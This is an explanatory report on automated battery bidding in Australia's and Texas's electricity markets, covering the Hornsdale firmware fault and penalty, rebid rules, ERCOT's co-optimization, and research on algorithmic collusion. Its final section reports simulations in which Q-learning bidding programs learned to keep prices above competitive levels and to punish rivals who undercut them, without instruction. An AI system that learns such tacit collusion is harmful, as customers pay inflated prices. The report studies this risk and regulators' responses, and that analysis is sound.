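The state government was also poorly placed to notice the fault. In November 2018, eight months before the update, the South Australian Auditor-General had warned that the state's controls gave no reasonable assurance that the battery would respond properly in an emergency. The owner's monthly reports did not contain enough reliable information to judge the battery's performance, and the state had neither audited them nor tested whether it could obtain the data to do so. Officials replied that the battery "continues to perform beyond expectations" and pointed to praise from AEMO and others. The battery was performing well at the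 time, but the state could not have relied on its own checks to detect a change.

After the fault, the company tightened its control of firmware updates and added tests after each one. Tesla supplied an automatic check of every frequency response, with an alarm. If a week passes without a major disturbance, such as a power station failing, the company now checks the battery's response to an ordinary small frequency deviation.

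### The penalty and the harm

On 28 June 2022 the court declared that the company had broken three market rules. It had made 690 offers that did not match the battery's technical characteristics, failed to comply with 185,738 dispatch instructions, and been unable to deliver what it was offering in 32,602 trading intervals. The figures are so large because market processes repeat so often. For example, the 690 offers amount to one a day for each of the six contingency services over 115 days. Besanko treated the breaches as a single course of conduct that followed from one update and the failure to notice its effect.

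The penalty was AU$900,000, plus AU$30,000 in costs. The company and the regulator had proposed the sum together, and Besanko accepted it as appropriate. For comparison, the company made a profit of AU$10.7 million in 2019. AEMO had paid it AU$6.43 million for contingency services during the fault. Separately from the penalty, AEMO recovered AU$3.38 million in March 2021 by deducting it from later payments. The company kept about 47% of the money, close to the share of the service it had been able to provide.

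In mitigation, the company argued that the breaches were accidental, did not involve senior managers and caused no actual loss or damage. It said it had promptly corrected the fault and improved its checks, had cooperated throughout and had no earlier breaches of this kind. It also said it had not profited, because it had repaid AEMO. Besanko accepted that the agreed facts supported all of these points. Neoen's managing director in Australia, Louis de Sambucy, blamed a defective firmware upgrade.

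Besanko still considered the conduct serious. The shortfall had impaired AEMO's ability to prepare for disturbances. He thought the penalty should encourage providers to look for such faults, because they are hard to detect from outside. Clare Savage, who chaired the Australian Energy Regulator, said it was vital that companies "do what they say they can do".

The settings fault caused no damage partly because of timing. At 6.06 pm on 16 November 2019, two days after Tesla restored the setting, a communications fault cut South Australia off from the other states. The state had been exporting 308 MW, so it now had too much generation, and frequency rose to 50.85 Hz. Hornsdale switched from discharging at 8 MW to charging at up to 56 MW, a swing of 64 MW. With the July setting still in place, it would have swung by about 30 MW at the same frequency. During the five hours before reconnection,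 AEMO ran so short of services to counter high frequency that it ordered the Olympic Dam mine to cut its consumption by 50 MW.

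## Automated bidding by batteries in Australia's electricity market

A large battery's energy bids can change every few minutes. Software now makes the "vast majority" of rebids by batteries and renewable generators in the National Electricity Market, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's compliance bulletin *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (2026). The same bidding rules apply to software and human traders. They require a reason for every rebid and forbid misleading rebids, and both requirements are harder to interpret when software made the decision.

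### How a battery changes its bid

A battery's owner must set the prices of its ten selling bands by 12.30 pm the day before, but can move quantities between the bands until dispatch. In practice, the last change has to arrive 20 to 30 seconds before dispatch, according to *With the benefit of hindsight* (2024), an article by the consultant Allan O'Neil on WattClarity, a site that analyses the NEM.

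Suppose a 100 MW battery holds 100 MWh at 5 pm, enough for an hour at full power. To keep the example short, its bid has only four price bands, at $100, $300, $1,000 and $10,000 per MWh.

| Time | Energy left | Highest price forecast for later | Offer | Market price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 pm | 100 MWh | $400 | 100 MW at $1,000 | $150 | Sells nothing |
| 5.30 pm | 100 MWh | $200 | 100 MW at $300 | $320 | Sells 100 MW for half an hour |
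| 6.00 pm | 50 MWh | $5,000 | 50 MW at $1,000 and 50 MW at $10,000 | $350 | Sells nothing |
| 7.00 pm | 50 MWh | None higher | No change | $5,000 | Sells 50 MW for an hour |

At 5 pm the software forecasts a later price of $400 per MWh, but it has no $400 price band. It offers the battery's energy at $1,000 to avoid selling too early, and would lower the offer to $300 once the peak arrived. By 5.30 the forecast has fallen and the current price of $320 appears to be the highest of the evening, so the software sells 50 MWh for $16,000. Then a transmission line fails and the forecast jumps. The software moves the remaining energy to a band well above ordinary prices and spreads it over an hour, earning $250,000 for the second 50 MWh.

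The software cannot add a price band at $600 that evening, and it can never offer above the market price cap. Within those limits, it can offer the battery's entire capacity only at unusually high prices or offer all of it for almost nothing, and it can change the offer again five minutes later.

Such quick adjustments became more valuable in October 2021, when AEMO began paying plants the price of each five-minute interval. It had previously paid the average price over half an hour, which reduced the reward for responding to a short price spike. Batteries also bid separately for each frequency service, so a single change in the energy they hold can require several new bids.

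Every large battery in the NEM uses some kind of bidding platform, according to WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*. No rule requires this, but an owner without a platform would need a large team of traders or would lose out badly to competitors. The best-known products are Autobidder, from Tesla, and Mosaic, from the American storage company Fluence.

### Seventy-three million rebids

Market participants made 5.4 million rebids in 2020 and 73 million in 2025, or about 200,000 a day, according to the AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026). Battery rebids rose from 2.6 million to 49 million. Little of the growth came from new plants, as the number of registered generating units rose from 295 to 420 while bids per unit rose from about 23,000 a year to 189,000.

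In 2025, 68 million bids were for frequency services and 12 million were for energy. Batteries made 73% of the energy bids, up from 29% in 2021, while coal, gas and hydro plants together made fewer than in 2021. The surge therefore comes mainly from the newer plants, whose owners rely most on bidding software. These totals do not measure how much power each rebid moved, so the effect of rebids on prices may not have grown fourteenfold as their number did.

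That effect is nevertheless growing, because batteries set the price most often when it matters most to customers. In March 2026 they set it in 46% of intervals between 5 and 9 pm, up from 16% a year earlier, according to the market analysts Modo Energy.

The AER expects frequent rebidding to make bids more closely match what plants can do, and rebids can bring cheaper plants into use when conditions change. The regulator found no sign of sustained market power across the NEM. But it found that automation makes companies' conduct harder to assess, and it described the volume of rebids as a significant challenge for its monitoring.

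### What counts as a reason

Participants must rebid "as soon as practicable" after learning of a material change in conditions that leads them to alter an offer. Each rebid must include a category of reason, the time of the change, the time the participant learned of it, and a brief, verifiable explanation. For rebids made shortly before dispatch, participants must also keep a fuller record made at the time of the decision. Separate clauses prohibit false or misleading bids and require owners to ensure that their plant can always deliver what it offers. Hornsdale's owner breached a delivery requirement of this kind in 2019.

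In the example above, the software could explain its 6 pm rebid by recording that the forecast for 7 pm had risen from $200 to $5,000 after a line failed. The regulator could check that against AEMO's published forecasts. Other rebids are harder to explain. An optimiser may move 15 MW to another band because the price forecast, the battery's charge and the value of frequency services have all changed slightly, even though no single change would have been enough. A note such as "change in forecast" would be true but explain very little.

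The AER suggests that owners record the instructions behind an automated rebid, including the triggers and their thresholds. It would also accept automatic logs if they capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each bidding decision. Someone could in principle use such a log to rerun an optimiser's calculation and see which input changed the bid, but rerunning a learned controller might reproduce the bid without making the reason any clearer.

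A bid is banned as misleading if the participant did not genuinely intend to honour it, or had no reasonable basis for implying that it would stand unless conditions changed. A program has no intentions in this sense, so the test has to apply to the company that chose and configured it. That works well enough if a trader deliberately sets software to make false offers.

A pattern that nobody planned would be harder to deal with. Suppose a program offers a battery's power cheaply for the evening and, day after day, moves it to the top price band a few minutes before the peak. Each rebid might come with an accurate reason, such as a new forecast, but other participants would still have planned around an offer that almost always changed. The regulator would have to compare bids over many days to find the problem, since each explanation would look acceptable by itself. Once the owner knew about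 the pattern, they would find it much harder to claim a reasonable basis for the early offers.

The Justice and Equity Centre, an Australian advocacy organisation, goes further in its *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026). It argues that there is currently no way to distinguish a legitimate reason for rebidding from a simple wish for more profit. But the two often coincide. In the example, a line failure prompted the battery to move to a higher band to make more money, which the rules allow. A test that disqualified every profitable rebid would stop batteries from saving energy for the hours when supply is shortest.

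Rebidding that raises prices also predates battery software. The AER found that coal plants' commercial rebids drove high prices between early May and early August 2024. In New South Wales, high cumulative prices over several days triggered a temporary price cap, which lasted from 8 to 15 May.

### An empty fleet in South Australia

On 30 July 2024 South Australia's batteries ran out of energy in the middle of a price spike. O'Neil reconstructed the evening from the batteries' bids and output. One link with Victoria was out of service, and planned work on a transmission line usually limited imports over the other to less than 50 MW, compared with the normal 600 MW or so. The batteries had been almost full, but held only enough energy for about an hour's output.

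At 5 pm AEMO forecast high prices within the hour and an end to the import limit at about 7 pm. The batteries sold at up to half their maximum power during the first price spike and had about three-quarters of their energy left just after 6 pm. Forecast prices then fell, and the batteries kept selling. Between 6.05 and 7.10 pm they delivered just under 160 MWh, about 40% of their storage capacity, at an average of AU$520 per MWh.

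But the line work overran. At about a quarter past seven the price jumped to AU$12,500, and AGL moved 140 MW of gas-fired capacity at its Barker Inlet plant to the price cap of AU$17,500. The second spike lasted 95 minutes. The batteries were little more than a third full when it began, and they used most of that energy within about 45 minutes.

The 160 MWh sold between the spikes earned about AU$82,000. O'Neil estimated that it could have earned up to AU$2.4 million in the second spike. The true loss was probably smaller, because the extra supply would have pushed the price down.

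AEMO's price forecast was a poor guide that evening because it uses the bids already in place, so it could not predict that a gas plant would rebid once the outage overran. By 6.40 pm, another part of the forecast showed the import limit lasting beyond 7.30 pm, although the price forecast showed no new spike. An experienced trader might have taken this as a warning and kept some energy in reserve, but O'Neil thought human bidders would also find such an evening difficult.

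A reader who commented on the article suggested that the software consider a range of possible prices. A 4% chance of a $15,000 price is worth $600 on average, more than a certain $500 now, so such software would have had good reason to hold back energy even if it forecast that another spike was unlikely. O'Neil could not inspect the software and had to estimate how much energy most of the batteries held, so it is uncertain how much of the loss came from the batteries' forecasts and how much from their owners' settings.

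During another price-cap event in South Australia, two batteries were buying electricity at AU$20,300 per MWh, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time*. The larger buyer, Templers, charged at an average of 3.5 MW, which would cost about AU$5,900 for each five-minute interval. Optigrid, a bidding-software company, said there could be causes other than a bidding mistake, such as an instruction from AEMO or the health of the equipment. In many cases, however, such charging results from the battery's own bids and forecast.

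Generators can also respond to bad data. On 10 August 2022, a software glitch produced extreme prices for contingency services in every region. The prices were later revised down, but WattClarity identified responses at 19 of 67 wind-farm units.

### Traders step in

Matt Grover, whose team at Fluence develops its bidding software, described in WattClarity how battery owners supervised the software during three days of high prices in June 2025. Owners use it at more than 20 large batteries. They can narrow the range of prices it uses, set minimum and maximum levels of stored energy, or override it with a manual bid. Some let the algorithm run alone on difficult days, while others add constraints.

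On 12 June prices in most regions reached five figures. Some batteries made unusually few rebids, and some offered power only within a narrow range of prices, which Grover took as signs of human control. Most of the batteries he examined in Victoria sold at full power for about AU$10,000 per MWh until they were empty. Almost none sold at the cap of AU$17,500, because the price reached the cap only after they had run out.

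Six days later, many batteries held back when prices first passed AU$1,000. Traders may have been hoping for a repeat of the first evening, but the higher prices never came. Victoria's batteries put only about half of their available energy into the most valuable 75 minutes of the day. On 26 June traders seem to have changed their approach again. Many ran their batteries at lower power to make the energy last longer, and accepted about AU$9,000 instead of waiting for AU$15,000.

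If Grover has read the bids correctly, human intervention did not always help. On 18 June, traders may have given too much weight to the previous week's events. A person can notice that a line outage is running late, as someone might have done in South Australia, but can also overreact to a recent disappointment. Grover inferred the traders' thinking from public data. His company sells both the software and advice on using it, so he has an interest in showing that the two work well together.

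Grover also questions the usual way of scoring batteries against a trader with perfect foresight. Most scored below 50% on 12 June, yet he thinks their owners would have been pleased. If even one or two more batteries had saved their energy for the AU$17,500 price, the price would not have risen that high. The whole fleet's 54% score for August 2026 may therefore understate how well it traded, since some of the missing revenue was never available to all the batteries at once.

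The 38 batteries in Grover's wider sample also spread their output over time. Most could run for only one or two hours at full power, but on 12 June they together behaved like one 830 MW battery that could run for four hours. Grover attributes this to differences in the owners' strategies and attitudes to risk. The benefit could shrink if the owners all adopted the same forecast and settings.

Bidding software also has to cope when the market stops working normally. AEMO suspended the market on 23 March 2026 and used suspension pricing, which takes prices from a schedule prepared in advance. WattClarity asked whether this influenced energy offers. An optimiser that kept planning around ordinary market prices could easily make poor choices, so its owner would need to adjust it or take over.

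If a failure of the dispatch process caused the suspension, AEMO can resume the market with as little as 30 minutes' notice, according to its *Guide to Market Suspension in the NEM*. That is only six dispatch intervals, so an owner needs to decide beforehand who may switch the software off and who may switch it back on. Grover gives similar advice for any day of extreme prices.

### A guideline postponed

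In December 2025 a government-commissioned review of the NEM's wholesale market, chaired by Tim Nelson and known as the Nelson Review, recommended that the market bodies and Australia's competition regulator jointly study the risks and opportunities of algorithmic bidding. They would use the results to shape regulation, including new rules if necessary. The review did not propose an immediate ban or licensing requirement.

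On 3 March, the AER (2026) opened a consultation on its rebidding guideline, which governs what a rebid reason must contain and how the regulator checks it. A separate reform for small resources had already prompted the review, and the AER also asked about the transparency of automated bidding, battery rebidding and the use of AI.

Suppliers and consumer advocates approach these questions differently. Fluence has argued that the law already prohibits collusion and market rules make owners responsible for their bids. It also considers bidding systems in the NEM fundamentally different from pricing algorithms in other industries. Tesla, as described earlier, opposed limits but was open to independent verification.

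The Justice and Equity Centre wanted the AER to keep investigating AI bidding, including the risk that programs might keep prices high without any agreement. It also wanted a rule change to give regulators adequate powers against manipulation through rebidding. It supported special duties for AI only if the regulator could enforce them in practice and they would meaningfully reduce the risks. The centre and the suppliers therefore disagree more about the regulator's powers than about whether AI needs separate rules.

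Fluence is right that owners are already responsible, but this is of limited use if the regulator cannot tell which of 73 million rebids to investigate. The bans on collusion and misleading bids do not solve that problem.

In June the AER postponed the new guideline because AEMO had proposed to pause the reform for small resources. The AER preferred to make all its amendments together once the new timetable was clear. It promised separate guidance on automated bidding in the meantime, and published the bulletin on 5 August.

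### What the bulletin expects

The Australian Energy Regulator defines automated bidding by how little people intervene, so even a simple rule that changes a bid's timing, price or quantity counts.

Owners should maintain "appropriate oversight". The regulator sees a higher risk where software sends bids directly to AEMO and the owner cannot verify or adjust them. It does not ask a person to approve every bid, which at the 2025 average would mean approving nearly two bids per unit every five minutes. Oversight can instead resemble what the traders did in June 2025.

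An owner that buys bidding software or services should also investigate the supplier. Suggested steps include understanding how the product complies with the rules, making sure the owner can adapt it, and monitoring or auditing it regularly. Owners should also track updates and technical problems and have a plan for when the service fails.

A battery's owner is liable if an automated bid breaks the rules, even if another company supplied the software. A supplier that was directly or indirectly involved may be separately liable, which gives suppliers a stronger reason to look for faults like Hornsdale's themselves.

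The AER also expects bids made through a supplier to be independent and to reflect each owner's equipment, portfolio and commercial aims. This matters because one company's software may bid for several competing owners.

None of the bulletin's expectations is binding. Its suggestions about records will become requirements only if the AER puts them into the postponed guideline, and nobody has to show the regulator that a bidding program works before connecting it to the market. But an owner with no record of how the software produced a misleading bid would find that bid harder to defend.

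## Battery offers under the Texas market rules

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid and wholesale market that serve most of the state. The grid had 18,795 MW of batteries in March 2026, according to Drake (2026) in *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*, a presentation by ERCOT's director of market design. In Australia, a battery's owner has to make sure the battery can deliver what the owner offers. In December 2025, Texas moved much of that check into ERCOT's software, along with some decisions that owners' software used to make.

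A scheduling company submits each battery's offers to ERCOT. Owners increasingly hire other firms to work out what to offer. Modo Energy (2025) found that third parties optimised 25% of the state's battery capacity in September 2025, up from 16% at the start of the year. These figures measure outsourcing and do not show how many offers came from software acting alone.

### One curve for charging and discharging

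The scheduling company submits a single curve for each battery, made up of ten pairs of prices and quantities. The curve runs from the battery's maximum charging rate, which counts as negative output, to its maximum discharging rate. The price can never fall along the curve, and the highest price at which the battery will buy must be lower than the lowest price at which it will sell. *Real-Time Co-Optimization + Batteries* (Ragsdale, 2025) gives the example of a 100 MW battery that buys at $4 per MWh, sells at $100 and does nothing at prices in between.

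Owners can replace the curve "anytime". About every five minutes, ERCOT's dispatch engine takes the latest version and combines it with live readings from the battery. Software therefore has more freedom to change prices in Texas than in Australia. The battery in the earlier example had no $400 price band, but in Texas its software could have sent a new curve with a price of $400.

The battery must then follow its instruction closely. If ERCOT tells it to discharge at 100 MW, a deviation of more than 3 MW in either direction incurs a charge.

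### Energy and reserves in one calculation

Like the NEM, ERCOT pays plants to keep capacity in reserve. Until December 2025 it assigned most reserves the day before, and the five-minute dispatch could not convert a reserved megawatt into energy when energy became more valuable. ERCOT also treated each battery as two machines, a generator and a controllable load.

The new system started at midnight on 5 December, according to ERCOT's *RTC+B* (2025). The engine now schedules energy and reserves together in every five-minute run. Suppose a battery offers energy at $100 per MWh and reserve at $0. If energy sells for $130 and reserve for $20, a megawatt earns $30 above its offer price as energy and $20 as reserve, so the engine uses it for energy. If the reserve price rises to $50, the engine holds that megawatt in reserve instead.

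Owners' software used to plan this split the day before and then keep it fixed. Companies could also move a reserve commitment from one of their plants to another, but they no longer can because ERCOT now assigns reserves to individual plants.

Battery owners still have to decide what their stored energy is worth. Skiles (2026) explains in *Impact of Energy Storage Resource (ESR) State of Charge (SOC)* that real-time dispatch uses a battery's present charge and its offers, but not its planned charge for later hours. Owners must therefore build their forecasts into their offers, and it remains up to them to avoid the problem that emptied South Australia's batteries in July 2024.

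Texas also still has a day-ahead market, which does not consider a battery's state of charge. Ragsdale warns that a careless company could "oversell" its battery there. The company would then have to settle the difference at real-time prices.

### How much energy a reserve needs

Every battery sends ERCOT five live values: its stored energy, the most and least it can hold, and its maximum charging and discharging power. The engine commits the battery only as far as these readings allow:

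stored energy − Σ (power committed × required hours) ≥ minimum charge

The required hours depend on the service. Under the version that ERCOT's board approved in June 2025, a battery needs enough energy for half an hour of regulation or of responsive reserve, which counters sudden drops in frequency. It needs enough for one hour of contingency reserve, which replaces lost supply, and four hours of non-spinning reserve, a slower backup. Drake listed the contingency and non-spinning requirements among the matters to revisit after the launch.

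The example is a 100 MW battery that can store 100 MWh, has a minimum charge of zero and has sold nothing else. The table includes a two-hour requirement for comparison.

| Required duration | Most reserve it can sell when full | Most reserve it can sell when half full |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 1 hour | 100 MW | 50 MW |
| 2 hours | 50 MW | 25 MW |
| 4 hours | 25 MW | 12.5 MW |

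A longer requirement also leaves the battery with less energy to sell. Suppose the full battery holds 40 MW in reserve and sells its other 60 MW as energy. With a one-hour requirement, it must keep 40 MWh, so it can sell for an hour. With a two-hour requirement, it must keep 80 MWh and reaches that limit after 20 minutes. The engine then has to cut either the energy or the reserve, whichever is worth less.

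### The dispute over penalties

In December 2022, ERCOT began requiring batteries that provide reserves to hold enough energy for an hour at full output, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Texas market saturation and new ERCOT rules to hit BESS finances*. Battery companies objected in *Joint ESR Comments to Commission Review of ERCOT Nodal Protocol Revision Request* (2023) that ERCOT had put the requirement into an operating manual without consulting market participants.

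A later formal rule would have required batteries selling reserves to meet state-of-charge requirements or face penalties. Such a rule could identify an empty battery before an emergency. But the trade group APA called these "pre-performance penalties", because a battery could break the rule without ever failing to deliver. It argued that no other kind of generator faced such a restriction, and that batteries had made up the shortfall when a nuclear plant tripped in June 2023.

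The argument involved commercial interests. Shell made the only filing in support, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Regulator quashes ERCOT state of charge rules for BESS*. Shell owned some batteries, but it also owned gas-fired plants, which had been losing reserve sales to batteries.

On 18 January 2024 the state's Public Utility Commission voted 3–0 to send the rule back. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, commissioners noted that gas and coal plants faced no similar penalties and worried that the rule would slow battery construction. Commissioner Cobos wanted to keep the reporting requirements because joint scheduling would need the data. In response, ERCOT's *PUCT Remand of NPRR1186* (2024) recommended a version without the compliance requirements, which the commission approved in April. From 27 June, batteries had to report their reserve commitments for the next hour,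 and ERCOT's dispatch limits accounted for the energy needed to support those commitments, according to ERCOT's *Additional Details for Implementation of NPRR1186* (2024).

Part of the dispute matters less now that ERCOT uses joint scheduling. The scheduling engine does not assign a battery more reserve than its reported charge can support, so ERCOT has less need to punish overselling.

The protection depends on accurate reports. Grid Status' *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (2026), an analysis by a market-data company, found that several batteries had reported being able to change output nearly 60 times faster than any other type of plant. ERCOT's validation rules should have rejected those values. Most batteries that were out of service reported a maximum charge of zero, but some kept reporting one as if they were available. A fault like Hornsdale's would also pass the new check, because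 a wrong droop setting weakens the response without changing the stored energy. ERCOT has the authority to test batteries without warning, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, and such a test could expose that kind of fault.

It is hard to tell how often batteries have failed to hold the reserves they promised. *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (McDonald, 2026), a presentation by the head of the independent market monitor, gives no count, but it identifies growing error in forecasts of batteries' charge as a "legitimate" problem for ERCOT.

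### Three evenings in May

Those forecasts come from the batteries' scheduling companies, which tell ERCOT how much charge each battery is expected to have at the start of every coming hour. Real-time dispatch does not use the forecasts, but another ERCOT program uses them to check whether the coming hours have enough supply, and recommends power stations to start if they do not. The program counts a battery's energy as supply only if the forecasts show its charge falling.

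Many companies submitted flat plans, with the same charge level in every hour. The program treated a full battery with a flat plan as one that would supply nothing all evening. Skiles reran the program for each of three days in May 2026 when it had recommended large amounts of extra capacity.

| Date | Planned fall in charge, 7–10 pm | Actual fall in charge, 7–10 pm | Largest forecast energy shortage | Capacity recommended for that hour |
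|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May | 6.2 GWh | 16.6 GWh | 2,400 MW | 2,700 MW |
| 12 May | 7.8 GWh | 18.5 GWh | 6,700 MW | 8,400 MW |
| 28 May | 7.1 GWh | 17.7 GWh | 5,200 MW | 4,600 MW, all that was available |

On 9 May the plans left out 10.4 GWh, an average of about 3,500 MW over the three hours, which was more than the whole forecast shortage. When Skiles replaced the plans with the batteries' actual charge, every recommendation for that day disappeared and those for the other two days shrank substantially.

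The test uses hindsight, which makes the alternative look somewhat better than it would have been in practice. The program ran at 6 am on 28 May, when no owner could have known exactly how the battery would trade that evening. Any extra power stations that ERCOT started would also have affected how the batteries behaved. But a flat plan was a poor guess for batteries that usually discharge after sunset, and a rough daily pattern would have been more accurate.

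The batteries supplied the energy on all three evenings, but the plans sent to the operator were wrong. A program can make good offers every five minutes and still send the operator a plan that stays wrong all day. ERCOT said it would take up the problem with the companies and might change its tools or rules if the plans did not improve. *Preliminary Response to IMM 2025 State of the Markets Report* (Collins, 2026) lists the effect of these plans among the points on which ERCOT and the monitor agree.

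### Reserves and prices since the battery boom

The monitor's wider figures are favourable to batteries. ERCOT averaged more than 11,000 MW of immediately available reserves in 2025, compared with about 5,000 MW between 2016 and 2022. McDonald attributes most of the increase to solar power and storage. ERCOT's main pricing formula adds a charge when reserves run low. That charge averaged $0.02 per MWh in 2025, its lowest annual average since it began.

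The cost of reserves also fell 74% in 2024, to $0.98 per MWh of demand, according to McDonald (2025) in *Independent Market Monitor (IMM) 2024 State of the Market Report*. Batteries can offer reserves at lower prices than gas plants because they give up less by staying out of the energy market, according to Energy-Storage.news.

ERCOT and the monitor disagree about how reassuring this is. McDonald argues that ERCOT now holds excessive reserves, which push down energy prices and weaken the incentive to build new plants. ERCOT replies that the monitor's measure counts the power available at one moment, while a battery can run out. McDonald answers that if this risk were substantial, shortages would have become more common, but they have become much rarer. That is a fair point, but 2025 was not the hardest test. The *Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) from Texas RE, which oversees reliability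 in the region, describes the summer as mild and wet. It also notes that batteries discharged more in the evenings because thermal plants broke down.

Batteries faced a harder test on 22 July 2026, when demand reached a record 91.1 GW at 6 pm, according to EIA (2026), the federal energy statistics agency. Demand minus wind and solar output also set a record at around 8 pm. Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust* (2026) reports that batteries discharged at up to 11,980 MW that day, a record for ERCOT, and that real-time prices stayed below day-ahead prices. Prices came under pressure only at about 10 pm, when the batteries were supplying less. They peaked at $378 per MWh, compared with the $5,000 cap they hit on a high-demand evening in August 2024.

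Batteries account for only part of the improvement, because solar output at its peak was 12.7 GW higher than on the 2024 evening and plenty of thermal plants were available. The late rise in prices also partly supports ERCOT's concern, since most batteries on its grid can run at full power for only an hour or two.

Joint scheduling has been running for less than a year. Drake reported that fewer transmission lines were limiting dispatch in March than in November, though the difference could be seasonal. By March, batteries had also won a larger share of contingency reserve and lost a little of the four-hour non-spinning reserve to coal, gas and flexible customers. Collins said the change had at first reduced the number of power stations ERCOT ordered to start outside the market. The May evenings showed that better real-time dispatch does not fix poor plans made hours earlier.

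### Who answers for an offer

Ragsdale's overview of the battery rules does not distinguish between offers made by software and offers made by people. It also does not mention any requirement to give a reason for each change to an offer, as Australia requires. Texas's general rule on market conduct, enforced by the Public Utility Commission, forbids companies from giving ERCOT false or misleading information or abusing market power. These duties fall on the market participant, so a company is still bound by them when its software makes the offers.

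| | Texas | Australia's NEM |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an offer | New prices and quantities at any time | New quantities until shortly before dispatch; prices fixed the day before |
| Energy behind an offer | ERCOT's engine limits awards to what the reported charge can support | The owner must make sure the battery can deliver |
| Offers made by software | No separate treatment in the battery rules | Same rules as for people, plus non-binding guidance |
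| Responsibility for misconduct | The market participant | The owner, and the software supplier if it was involved |

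## Whether bidding algorithms could learn to keep prices high

The bidding rules in Texas and Australia mostly deal with one company's offers at a time. Even when every offer follows the rules, customers can pay too much if several companies stop competing hard on price. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Batteries now often set the evening price in the NEM, so regulators and researchers have asked whether bidding software could learn to collude tacitly.

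Software could also help keep prices high without learning to collude. One vendor might bid for several competing owners and treat their batteries as a group. A rival might work out how a program bids and exploit the pattern. A company big enough to move the price by itself might use software to do so. Each of these would leave different evidence and need a different remedy.

### When it pays not to compete

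Suppose two batteries compete every evening to sell 100 MWh. Each has 100 MWh stored, which it could sell at another time for $100 per MWh. A gas plant would supply the same energy for $310 per MWh. The lowest price band that either battery can use without losing money is $120 per MWh.

| Offers | Energy sold | Profit that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Both at $120 | 50 MWh each | $1,000 each |
| Both at $300 | 50 MWh each | $10,000 each |
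| One at $290, the other at $300 | 100 MWh by the cheaper battery | $19,000 for the cheaper battery |

On any single evening, a battery earns most by undercutting a rival that offers $300. But if the rival then offers $120 every evening, the battery earns only $1,000 a night. Whether it undercuts depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar of profit earned one round later.

Let C be the profit from sharing the high price, D the profit from undercutting it once, and N the profit under normal competition. Sharing the high price forever is worth C ÷ (1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D + δN ÷ (1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good when

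δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

In the example, the threshold is (19,000 − 10,000) ÷ (19,000 − 1,000), or 0.5. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth about 0.9997 of a dollar today, so almost any company would be patient enough. If ten such batteries shared the sales, the threshold would rise to about 0.90, which is still easy to meet.

A lack of patience therefore rarely prevents collusion. The companies would also have to settle on the same high price without discussing it, notice when someone undercuts it, and respond. These steps are hard for human traders in a market with many plants and constantly changing conditions. They might be easier for software that reads every published bid.

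### Programs that learn by trial and error

Much of the research uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated value, called Q, for each action in each situation. Here the situation could be the two batteries' offers on the previous evening, and the action would be tonight's offer. After each round the program updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

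The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old estimates. Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.9, and the program's estimates for undercutting and for holding the high price are both $100,000. It undercuts and earns $19,000, but the rival starts a price war, which has an estimated value of $10,000. The new estimate for undercutting is 0.9 × 100,000 + 0.1 × (19,000 + 0.9 × 10,000), or $92,800. Holding the high price now has the higher estimate, although nobody instructed the program to cooperate.

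In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market with a few sellers. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), Seredyński and Tsaousoglou quote Calvano and colleagues' explanation that the programs learned "purely by trial and error", without communicating or knowing anything about the market beforehand. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that programs using neural networks could also learn to charge high prices without being told to.

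High prices in such an experiment do not prove that the programs have learned to collude. Q-learning programs have to try random actions to learn what each is worth, and they usually experiment less as training goes on. If they stop too early, they may keep charging a high price because they never learned that undercutting is more profitable. A competitor with better software could then take their sales, and they would have no strategy for responding. To tell the difference, a researcher has to make one program undercut the others and watch how the others respond.

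### A simulated electricity market

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran this test on a small simulated grid with four generators of about 40 MW each. Each generator's software had data on that generator's sales and profit and on the price at every point on the grid, but not on the other generators' bids. The researchers varied demand, costs and whether power lines limited flows to create 18 versions of the market. Prices rose furthest above the competitive level when the lines limited flows, because some generators then faced less competition.

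The researchers chose three of the most suspicious versions for closer study. In two of them, when one generator began to maximise its immediate profit, others temporarily lowered their bids and then returned to roughly their old strategies. This cost the first generator money, as punishment would. In the third, the others did not respond this way, and the generator kept its gains. They attributed the high prices in that version to ordinary market power.

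They also retrained the programs with almost no memory and little weight on future profit. The punishments disappeared, which supports the idea that the programs had learned them as a long-term strategy. But the programs' normal bids did not consistently fall. Much of the high price therefore came from limits on the power lines, and the experiment does not show how much collusion added.

Training took 100,000 rounds, which would last 347 days in a market that sets prices every five minutes. For the first two weeks the software would bid at random, at its owner's expense. Demand and costs stayed the same throughout each simulation, while a real market changes with the weather and as new batteries arrive. A program might face different rivals by the time it had learned how the original ones behaved.

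An owner could avoid some of this delay by training software in a simulator. AEMO sells access to an offline copy of its dispatch engine, so an owner could test bids without risking money, but would still have to guess how rivals would react.

Other features of the simulation limit what it can show about batteries. During training, the part of the software that judged the bids could use joint market information that competing companies would not normally share. The four generators also never ran out of energy. A battery needs stored energy to punish a rival by undercutting it, and may have none left by late evening.

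The programs also had the same design. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) gave its programs different learning settings and found it difficult to reach an outcome where all of them made more than competitive profits. Owners in the NEM choose their own risk limits and do not all use the same software, so learned collusion may be harder there than in simulations with identical programs. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their results an "alarm bell" and say they are not conclusive.

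### Evidence from petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer. In the best-known study, Assad and colleagues examined German petrol stations that had adopted pricing algorithms. Average profit margins rose by 9%, and by 29% where two stations competed in the same postcode, according to *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper from the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the NEM's rules. One would expect tacit collusion to raise margins more where there are only two competitors, since each has only one rival to watch.

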